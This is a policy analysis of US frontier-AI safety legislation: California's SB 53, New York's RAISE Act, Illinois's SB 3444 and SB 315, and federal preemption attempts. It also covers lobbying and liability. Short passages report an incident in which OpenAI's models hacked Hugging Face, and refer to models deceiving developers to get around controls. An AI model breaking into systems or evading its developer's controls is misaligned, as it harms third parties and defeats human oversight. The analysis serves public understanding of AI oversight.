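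After the veto, Newsom commissioned the expert report that Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025. One of the group's three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The report favoured public disclosure of risks, independent evaluation, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to follow it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, the new version would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 so that the small auditing industry had time to grow. Developers would also have had to disclose whether they could shut a model down.

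By September neither provision was left. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of the audits among several changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns":

- Revenue: the threshold for the fuller duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Penalties: the maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Updates: the attorney general lost the power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology now recommends changes each year, and the legislature decides.
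- Incidents: some kinds count only if they cause actual harm.
- Whistleblowers: contractors lost their protection, including outside testers and auditors.
- Internal use: developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments and no longer have to publish them.

Most of the organised opposition came from trade groups. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. The committee credits the opposition as a whole, so it is hard to trace any one change to a particular company.

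The trade groups failed to get some of what they wanted, including 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, an exemption for models that unrelated firms had substantially modified, and a law without special whistleblower rules for AI. They also argued that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. The expert report had also advised against thresholds based on company size. Legislators had added the revenue test to spare start-ups, and Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, praised the exemption for smaller firms.

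The expert report therefore accounts for SB 53's reliance on disclosure, but not for its lack of audits or its revenue test.

The move to confidential summaries is easy to defend, because a detailed public account of how a model might get around its developer's controls could help someone attack it. The new definition of an incident is harder to justify. The July version covered any theft of a model's weights, but under the signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury or leads to a catastrophe. A report would be most useful before the thief uses the weights, which might not happen for months. Early reporting is clearly possible, since the EU's code of practice already asks for reports of serious breaches within days.

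### Would developers have left?

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He wanted the federal government to handle the national security risks. Meta wrote that the bill would make the state an unfavourable place to develop AI, and would discourage open releases by making developers liable for what other people did with their models. Google also wrote to Wiener with its concerns.

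Investors argued on behalf of smaller companies. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, told Wiener that the bill's shifting thresholds would burden start-ups. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter that more than a hundred of them signed. Several of California's Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Roll Call (2024) reported that they stressed its likely effect on open-source software and argued that a developer cannot fully control how others use its model.

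Anthropic instead offered in July to support the bill if Wiener removed a planned new agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted several of its proposals, and Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The bill Newsom vetoed was therefore already a compromise. According to Tech Policy Press, the first version called for developers to determine that a model "lacks hazardous capabilities", a far more demanding standard than reasonable care.

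According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Wiener replied to OpenAI that SB 1047 would apply to every company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Moving to Texas therefore would not have exempted OpenAI unless it also gave up its customers in California, a state of about 39 million people. Companies might have challenged the law's reach in court, but in 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs.

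Kwon was writing about engineers and entrepreneurs, and he did not threaten to move OpenAI itself. A more reasonable version of the claim is that founders may avoid a state because they expect further laws, some of which, such as employment or tax laws, do depend on location. But SB 1047 itself would have affected few founders, since it covered only developers that spent more than $100 million training a model from scratch, or more than $10 million modifying a model the bill already covered.

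In his veto message, Newsom mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his stated objections were about the bill's design. It is unclear how much weight he gave to warnings that AI companies would leave the state.

### OpenAI's August 2025 letter

OpenAI tried a different approach to SB 53. Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, an August 11 letter to Newsom from the company's chief global affairs officer, asked for substituted compliance. A frontier developer would count as meeting California's requirements if it signed the EU code of practice or a similar framework, or if it entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for national security risks. OpenAI already worked with the center and had just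 announced that it would sign the code.

Lehane had some good arguments. The EU code covers much of the same ground as the California bill, often in more detail, so a company subject to both would duplicate some work. Federal testers can use classified information and specialist knowledge that a state does not have. OpenAI (2025) also warned that a "patchwork" of state laws could slow innovation without improving safety. Lehane separately asked for exemptions for start-ups and suggested that harsh liability rules could push them out of California, a milder version of the previous year's warning.

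The proposal's weakness is that signing would have been enough to comply, so under the letter's wording a developer could have signed the EU code, neglected it and still counted as compliant in California. Even the EU does not treat a signature as proof of compliance. A federal agreement could be weaker still, because the company would help negotiate its terms and might agree only to tests for a few dangers. Neither arrangement would have replaced SB 53's whistleblower protections or its duty to publish a full framework.

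*The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the pseudonymous author nomadsvagabonds, called the letter "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage". The letter was closer to a request for a carve-out, because OpenAI needed the state's consent to use either route.

SB 53 adopted a small part of the idea. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. If it breaks them, it also violates SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules no longer meet the conditions.

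OpenAI had asked for much more than the clause grants. The clause covers only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents, which excludes the EU code and a company's private agreement with an agency. It applies only to incident reports, so the developer must still publish its framework and risk summaries. Its main flaw is that the federal rules need not require reports to California, so the state might not learn of incidents at companies based there.

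### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53 because it prohibited developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul then took six months to decide on the bill. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, noted that New York's governor can delay a decision until the end of the year. Hochul often used the time to negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that legislators agree to pass after she signs. Opponents therefore needed to persuade only Hochul. The AI Alliance, a group whose members include Meta and IBM, ran online advertisements against the bill that autumn. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would campaign against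 Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress.

Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Her reason, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending law, S. 8828, replaced the whole text. Much of the new wording came from California, but New York legislators kept several provisions of their own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

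| Provision | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for the fuller duties, above 10^26 operations | More than $100 million in training costs | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Unreasonably risky models | No release | No ban | No ban |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
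| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Start date | Earlier than 2027 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |

Hochul had a point about specificity, since courts would have had to decide much of what "unreasonable risk" meant. But vague wording does not explain why the penalties had to fall by 90%. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the cut as bringing the penalties closer to SB 53's. The loss of the release ban matters more for oversight. New York can punish a developer for hiding a risk or breaking its own framework, but the Act no longer lets the state object to a dangerous release that the developer has honestly described.

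The amended law, as set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is still stricter than California's in several ways:

- Incidents: the 72 hours begin once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.
- Supervision: a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and large developers will pay its costs.
- Registration: a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement about itself. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it.
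- Internal risks: the office must agree to any alternative to the normal three-month schedule for sending in risk summaries. In California the developer can choose its own reasonable schedule.
- Federal reports: New York accepts equivalent federal rules on incidents, as California does, but the developer must send the state a copy of each report at the same time.

The last rule fixes the flaw in California's clause while adding almost no burden for the companies. New York protects whistleblowers less than California does, because the amended Act has no section on them and employees must rely on the state's general labour law. The Act also shares California's narrow definition of an incident, so faster reporting will not help with a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

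### The bills OpenAI endorsed in 2026

A year after asking for a way around SB 53, OpenAI asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August the company proposed requiring developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

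The request came a month after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an incident that exposed a gap in the law. As far as is publicly known, nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. SB 53 would have required a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over each of those conditions. A duty to monitor for and report break-ins would be much clearer.

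Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from younger competitors, although he also thought they might be necessary. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused great cost and delay. If California limited the new duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, most start-ups would be exempt, but applying them to every developer above the compute threshold would make Kimura's concern more serious. OpenAI made its proposal only ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, which left little time to act on it.

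On September 9, OpenAI endorsed four other California bills and called for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Lehane has called this use of state laws to build a national standard "reverse federalism".

| Bill | Main effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets up a voluntary system in which independent organisations assess AI systems | Signed September 9, 2026 |
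| AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence | Signed September 9, 2026 |
| AB 1864 | Requires screening safeguards for gene synthesis, to make biological weapons harder to produce | Became law September 30, 2026 |
| SB 1119 | Protects children who use companion chatbots | Passed the Assembly August 31, 2026, and returned to the Senate |

These endorsements are evidence that OpenAI does not always seek lighter rules, but their timing weakens that evidence. LegiScan's *CA SB813* shows that both chambers approved the assessment bill on August 30, the Assembly by 67 to 6 and the Senate with no votes against. Newsom signed it on the day of OpenAI's announcement. The company risked little by giving public support at that stage, and doing so probably changed nothing. However, it had written to Newsom in favour of the children's bill, SB 1119, on August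 28, before the Assembly's vote.

The bills also place few new duties on frontier developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864* (2026) shows that the gene synthesis bill regulates the makers and sellers of the equipment, not AI companies. SB 1119 would affect OpenAI directly, but it addresses children's safety, not catastrophic risk. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the bill's framework as voluntary, so a developer can decline an assessment.

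California therefore still lacks the audit duty that legislators removed from SB 53, while Illinois has since enacted one. Legislators had planned to delay audits until 2030 because there were too few qualified auditors. The two laws Newsom signed on September 9 weaken that argument for waiting by creating a system for recognising auditors.

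## Illinois: a proposed shield against liability for catastrophes

California's SB 53 did not change people's rights to sue AI developers. In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, which would have removed many of those rights when a frontier developer's model helped cause a catastrophe. A developer that had published two safety documents would not have been liable unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI testified for the bill in April but disavowed the liability clause in May. The bill stalled that month, and in July Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits and does not change developers' liability.

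### What SB 3444 offered

The bill, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, protects developers only from claims over "critical harms". A critical harm kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or does at least $1 billion of damage to property. A frontier model must also have caused or "materially enabled" it in one of two ways:

- Weapons: someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
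- Autonomous conduct: the model acts with no meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

A model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it or spent more than $100 million on computing power. There is no revenue test, so the shield would have protected the largest companies and any smaller ones that trained such a model.

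To qualify, a developer has to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its test results at release. The protocol summarises how the company tests for critical harms, what results would concern it, what it would do about them and how it protects the model's weights. The bill sets no minimum for any of these. For example, the protocol has to say "whether and how" the developer will use outside assessors, so a company could comply by saying it won't use any.

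The bill also has three shortcuts:

- EU or federal commitments: a developer that has written a similar protocol counts as meeting the conditions if it agrees to be bound by the requirements adopted under the AI Act's article on codes of practice. An agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models also works.
- Similar models: a developer needs no new documents if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference from a model it has already evaluated.
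- Other states: a developer complies with the bill if it complies with another state's "substantially similar" framework.

OpenAI had asked California for something like the first shortcut in August 2025, but that proposal would have reduced companies' paperwork, while the Illinois bill would have given them immunity from lawsuits. The EU does not give that immunity to companies that sign its code. An EU directive that applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, makes software developers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were careful. Similarly, SB 53 grants no immunity, but under the third shortcut a company could apparently have used its compliance with that law to claim immunity in Illinois.

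### Negligence, recklessness and strict liability

Tort law, which decides when one party must compensate another for harm, uses several standards of fault.

- Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and that the failure caused the harm.
- Recklessness is going ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk.
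- Strict liability makes the defendant pay however careful it was. Courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and to manufacturers whose products leave the factory with a defect.

SB 3444 would have ruled out negligence and strict liability for critical harms, leaving developers liable only for recklessness or intent. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, as saying this set the bar "very low", because liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. However, courts have not settled whether training a frontier model is such an activity, and many claims against developers would probably be for negligence.

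Other bills before the Illinois legislature went in the opposite direction. The privacy group EPIC (2026) testified for one that would have made chatbot providers strictly liable for harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) dealt with product liability suits over defective design and inadequate warnings.

### A skipped test and 150 deaths

Suppose developers routinely test whether a new model can help someone make a chemical weapon. One company skips the test because two teams each assume the other has done it. A user then makes a nerve agent with the model's help and kills 150 people.

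Under ordinary tort law, the families can sue both the attacker, who probably has little money, and the developer, which has plenty. They would sue the developer for negligence, and they could lose. The developer would argue that it owed no duty to strangers, that the attacker's crime was the real cause, and that the test might not have caught the problem. The families would answer that the test was meant for this kind of attack. If they win and the court puts at least 25% of the fault on the developer, Illinois law generally lets them collect the full award from it.

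Under SB 3444 the result depends on details that have little to do with how careless the company was.

| Version of the case | Ordinary tort law | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's protocol never mentioned the test | Families can sue for negligence | No claim against the developer |
| The protocol promised the test | Families can sue for negligence | Families can sue, unless the developer qualifies through an EU or federal commitment |
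| Managers knew the model could help make nerve agents and released it anyway | Families can sue for recklessness | Families can sue for recklessness |
| The attacker used ordinary explosives | Families can sue for negligence | Families can sue, because this is not a critical harm |
| The nerve agent killed 90 people and injured nobody else | Families can sue for negligence | Families can sue, because fewer than 100 people were harmed |

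The first two rows give a company a reason to promise less, because it could lose its immunity by breaking a commitment in a detailed protocol, while a vague protocol is easy to follow. The last row is harder to defend. If courts awarded an average of $5 million per death, a negligent developer would face claims of $495 million for 99 deaths and nothing for 100.

Suppose the test costs $2 million, including the delay to the release, and lowers the chance of this attack by one percentage point. The claims for 150 deaths come to $750 million, so the test prevents an expected $7.5 million of harm. A company that expects to lose every such case saves $5.5 million on average by testing. If it expects to lose only a third of them, the test still saves an expected $2.5 million in damages, which is more than it costs. With the shield, the company would owe no damages if it skipped the test, and it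 would save $2 million.

By shielding developers from negligence liability for catastrophes, SB 3444 would have weakened their incentive to test without adding another in its place. The incentives that would remain already exist today. A developer linked to a massacre would lose customers and might face new laws. It would also still have to worry about smaller disasters, which the same test might prevent. And because SB 3444 was a state bill, victims elsewhere could try to sue under their own states' laws.

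### What other shields required in exchange

Congress has limited an industry's liability before. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post. A year earlier, a New York court had held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress did not want to punish companies for moderating. It required little in exchange, mainly that services tell their customers about parental control software. Platforms can still face federal criminal charges and copyright claims. The law probably does not protect an AI developer in the same way, because a chatbot composes its answers rather than carrying what other people wrote.

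The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with a problem closer to that of frontier AI. Power companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only part of the possible damage. Congress capped the industry's liability but ensured there would be money for victims. The operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damage exceeds that, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. After a major release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The federal government also licenses and inspects the reactors.

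Under a similar scheme for AI, the families in the example would receive their $750 million, with $500 million from the developer's insurer and $250 million from the rest of the industry. Other developers would share the bill, so they would have a reason to complain about a competitor that skipped its tests. Critics of Price-Anderson call the cap a subsidy because operators do not pay to insure against the worst accidents. SB 3444 had a much larger subsidy and no fund. It required a little more of companies than Section 230 does, but Section 230 was written for defamation and similar claims, and victims of defamation can at least sue the person who wrote the post.

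Other bills have offered protection in return for disclosure or certification. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would have shielded developers from some claims over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals used their products. A developer would have had to publish a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and recklessness would have remained outside the shield. Congress has not passed it. That bill was easier to justify than SB 3444, because a professional stands between the model and the patient or client, and is usually insured. California's SB 813, the voluntary assessment bill that Newsom signed in September 2026, began in 2025 as a plan to give developers a defence against injury claims if a private body had certified their models. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme for similar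 bodies in 2026, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

### OpenAI's support and its retreat

In April 2026, WIRED first reported the two companies' split over the bill. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI told Munis that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework.

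Some kind of shield has better arguments in its favor than the ones OpenAI gave. The attacker is the main wrongdoer in a case like the nerve agent attack, and juries may judge a developer harshly in hindsight for skipping a precaution that few people thought important at the time. Damages from a catastrophe could also exceed what any company can pay or insure. These are reasons to define the standard of care clearly, or to cap damages and require insurance, but they do not justify letting a plainly careless company pay nothing.

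Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, because the bill had an exception for recklessness. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois* reported, citing WIRED, that Anthropic had been working behind the scenes to change or kill the bill. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought it might be the worst state AI bill ever.

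The bill's text gives little support for Gizmodo's suggestion that OpenAI's position was connected to the lawsuits it faced from families of people who had killed themselves after talking to ChatGPT. Each of those suits concerns one death, while the shield required at least 100 deaths or injuries.

In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the shield for an endorsement.

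Part of this is believable, since SB 3444 did accept the EU and federal commitments that OpenAI wanted states to recognise. But a supporter could not have overlooked the shield, because the bill contained almost nothing else. It did not require any developer to publish anything, and its safety documents were only conditions for receiving immunity. According to Transformer, Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". Still, OpenAI retreated fairly quickly, giving up the provision that would have been worth the most to it and supporting a stricter bill.

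The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), the official record of SB 3444, shows that senators postponed the bill's deadline three times. On May 22, they sent it back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go, without a floor vote.

### SB 315

Anthropic had backed a stricter rival bill, SB 3261, which legislators later moved into SB 315. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, had supported that bill from the start. According to Munis, its April version also required a child protection plan and made developers liable if their models caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. Neither provision is in the signed law.

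Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Its framework, risk summaries and incident reports follow SB 53 and the RAISE Act closely. The main addition, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as unique among the three states, is a yearly independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these terms:

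- Scope: the audit applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations whose yearly revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeds $500 million.
- Dates: the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.
- Independence: neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
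- Access: the auditor can see unredacted documents, although the company may ban note-taking and insist that the work happen on its premises.
- Publication: within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.
- Penalties: the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

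The law does not let individuals sue over a violation, but it expressly preserves the rights they already have. The families in the nerve agent case could therefore bring the same negligence claim as before. An audit report might even help them, since a company would have difficulty arguing that it took reasonable care if its own auditor had already written that it was skipping tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315 before it passed in May (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Capitol News Illinois that laws like this one were creating "a de facto nationwide approach" in the absence of federal action. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to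 mitigate risks*).

Several trade groups opposed the audit. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) told Pritzker that there were no broadly recognised certification standards or licensing structures for AI auditors, and asked him to veto the bill. NetChoice's *VETO Letter SB 315* (2026) warned that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk fines of up to $3 million. In earlier testimony, NetChoice (2026) had complained that terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk", which does not appear in the signed law, were vague.

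The trade groups were right that the standards barely exist. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which is clear enough for a company's accounts but not yet for its safety work. But the duty starts almost 18 months after the signing, and the deadline gives auditors a reason to develop the standards. The auditor's task is also narrower than the objections suggest. The auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, and can check much of that from records, such as whether a promised test took place.

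The audit's narrowness is also its main weakness. Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, told Dougherty that a company could carry out every step of its framework, pass the audit and still release something dangerous. If the framework in the nerve agent case had not included the chemical weapons test, the auditor could have found the company fully compliant. SB 3444 has the same problem, because both bills let the company decide what to promise. But SB 315 does not grant immunity in return, so a company that promises too little can still face a jury trial.

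SB 315 also allows substituted compliance, meaning a developer may follow a federal standard instead of the state's rules. The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls the clause broader than those in California and New York, which cover only incident reports. It is also harder to use, because the federal standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Under SB 3444, an agreement with a federal agency would have been enough.

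## Federal preemption: attempts to override state AI laws

Valid federal law overrides state law under the US Constitution, so Congress could preempt the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois all at once. Without preemption, a developer that moves to Texas still has to follow California's safety law if it keeps its customers in California, and lobbying one legislature at a time is slow. Preemption works as a carve-out when Congress removes the duties that states impose and puts little in their place, because companies then avoid both state and federal oversight.

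Between March 2025 and November 2026, AI companies, the White House and members of Congress made at least eight proposals to preempt state AI laws. Congress has passed none of them. The early proposals included almost no federal duties in exchange, while some of the later ones would regulate frontier developers more strictly than any state does.

### Floors and ceilings

Suppose a state requires developers to report any theft of a model's weights within three days, and Congress then passes a law that sets the deadline at ten days. If the federal deadline is a floor, states may be stricter and the three-day rule survives, but if it is a ceiling, no state can require the report in less than ten days.

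| What Congress passes | Deadline in this state | Deadline in a state with no law of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 days | None |
| A ten-day floor | 3 days | 10 days |
| A ten-day ceiling | 10 days | 10 days |
| A ban on state rules, with no federal duty | None | None |

The first state loses nothing under a federal floor. Under a ceiling, it might wait up to a week longer for a report, but every other state gains a rule it lacked. That could be worthwhile if most states would never have acted. But a ceiling also prevents the first state from shortening its deadline later, when a stolen model might be far more dangerous. A ban on state laws with no federal rule to replace them has no offsetting benefit, because it removes the duty to report everywhere.

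### The ten-year moratorium

In March 2025, AI companies sent the Trump administration their suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI asked for federal preemption of state laws and a "purely voluntary" national framework, according to the newsletter Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also asked for preemption, although Google wanted a unified framework for frontier models to replace the state laws. The trade group TechNet suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed.

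House Republicans went further in the budget bill they passed by one vote that May. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The provision created no federal duty. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had told a conference in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing", but he became one of the provision's main supporters.

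The text exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI the same as other systems with comparable functions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, which sets out the opponents' case, argues that the second exception was empty because AI usually replaces a person rather than a comparable system. On that reading, a state could not have enforced its speed limits against a self-driving car. A court might well have read the exception more broadly, but the wording gave any company facing a state lawsuit a new defence to try. The campaign group Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws at risk.

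In the Senate, a budget bill needs only a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but every provision must affect the budget. To keep the moratorium in the budget bill, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied it to $500 million in new money for BEAD, a federal programme that extends internet access to underserved areas. A state that took any of the new money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. If it broke that condition, it would have risked losing its share of the programme's existing $42.5 billion.

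The Senate version would have put the most pressure on poor and rural states, which would have found the BEAD money hardest to refuse. Montana's BEAD allocation equals 22% of its state budget, while New York's equals only 0.3%, according to Obsolete. California and New York could have turned the money down and kept regulating, so the Senate version was worth much less to frontier developers than the House version, which applied to every state.

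The provision split both the industry and the Republican party. A lobbying group backed by Meta spent more than a million dollars on advertising in support of it, and the Financial Times reported that a lobbyist working for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was pushing for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt an instrument" because it would keep states from acting but provide no national policy. Forty state attorneys general objected, as did dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for people's rights to their own voice and image, then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

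Obsolete writes that Congress had never really preempted state laws before without replacing them with federal rules. There is at least a partial precedent in the 1998 ban on new state taxes on internet access, which Congress passed without imposing a federal tax and later made permanent. But this gives little support to a moratorium on safety rules, because an untaxed internet connection does not endanger people in the way a faulty medical AI system may.

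### The executive order and the White House framework

Republican leaders in the House tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. On December 11, 2025, without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to BEAD money not needed for building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

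An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and there is no general federal AI statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". But a state could still drop its rules to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money.

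In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also asked for comments on a draft policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Such a statement explains how an agency reads the law and does not bind the courts. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

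On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress its own legislative framework, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It recommended that states lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI or to penalise developers for other people's crimes, but keep their child protection laws. It proposed no new AI regulator and relied on existing agencies and industry standards. Frontier developers would have been freed from state safety laws without taking on a comparable federal duty. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

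### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado replaced its AI law under this kind of pressure before any court had ruled on it. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 applied to systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the companies using the systems also had to assess their likely effects. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. They could not agree on the changes, so in August 2025 they moved the starting date from February to June 30, 2026.

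Trump's December order singled out the law as an example of overreach. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, arguing that it violated the company's freedom of speech by dictating what its models could produce. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side later that month. It argued that the law denied people equal protection because it prohibited unintentional discrimination but allowed companies to discriminate to increase diversity. Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement while the case was pending.

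On May 14, Polis signed a replacement law built around notices to the people affected. Broadband Breakfast quotes EPIC as saying that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". xAI thus avoided the heavier duties without having to win its case. The lawsuit was only one cause of the change. The governor had wanted changes for two years and many Colorado businesses had lobbied for them, but the suit added a deadline and a powerful ally.

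The episode had little effect on the oversight of frontier models because the Colorado law dealt with discrimination, not catastrophic risk. But the constitutional arguments could return, because a state that requires a company to publish a safety framework is also compelling it to speak. A developer could build on xAI's free speech claim to challenge SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### Reverse federalism

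OpenAI changed its request on June 2, 2026, when it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law. The blueprint proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Congress would adopt what the states had already agreed on, instead of the states adapting to what Congress has done, as they normally do.

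Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argued that until Congress acts, states should pass laws that mirror one another, creating a national standard in practice. Each law would require a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and independent audits. The federal government would lead testing of the most advanced models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers would also have to maintain strong security and protect whistleblowers.

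This is a large change from a "purely voluntary" framework. Most of these duties already apply to OpenAI in at least one state, or soon will, so the company gives up little by accepting them nationally. But a federal audit duty would also apply to any competitor that stayed out of Illinois, and it would be harder to repeal than a state one.

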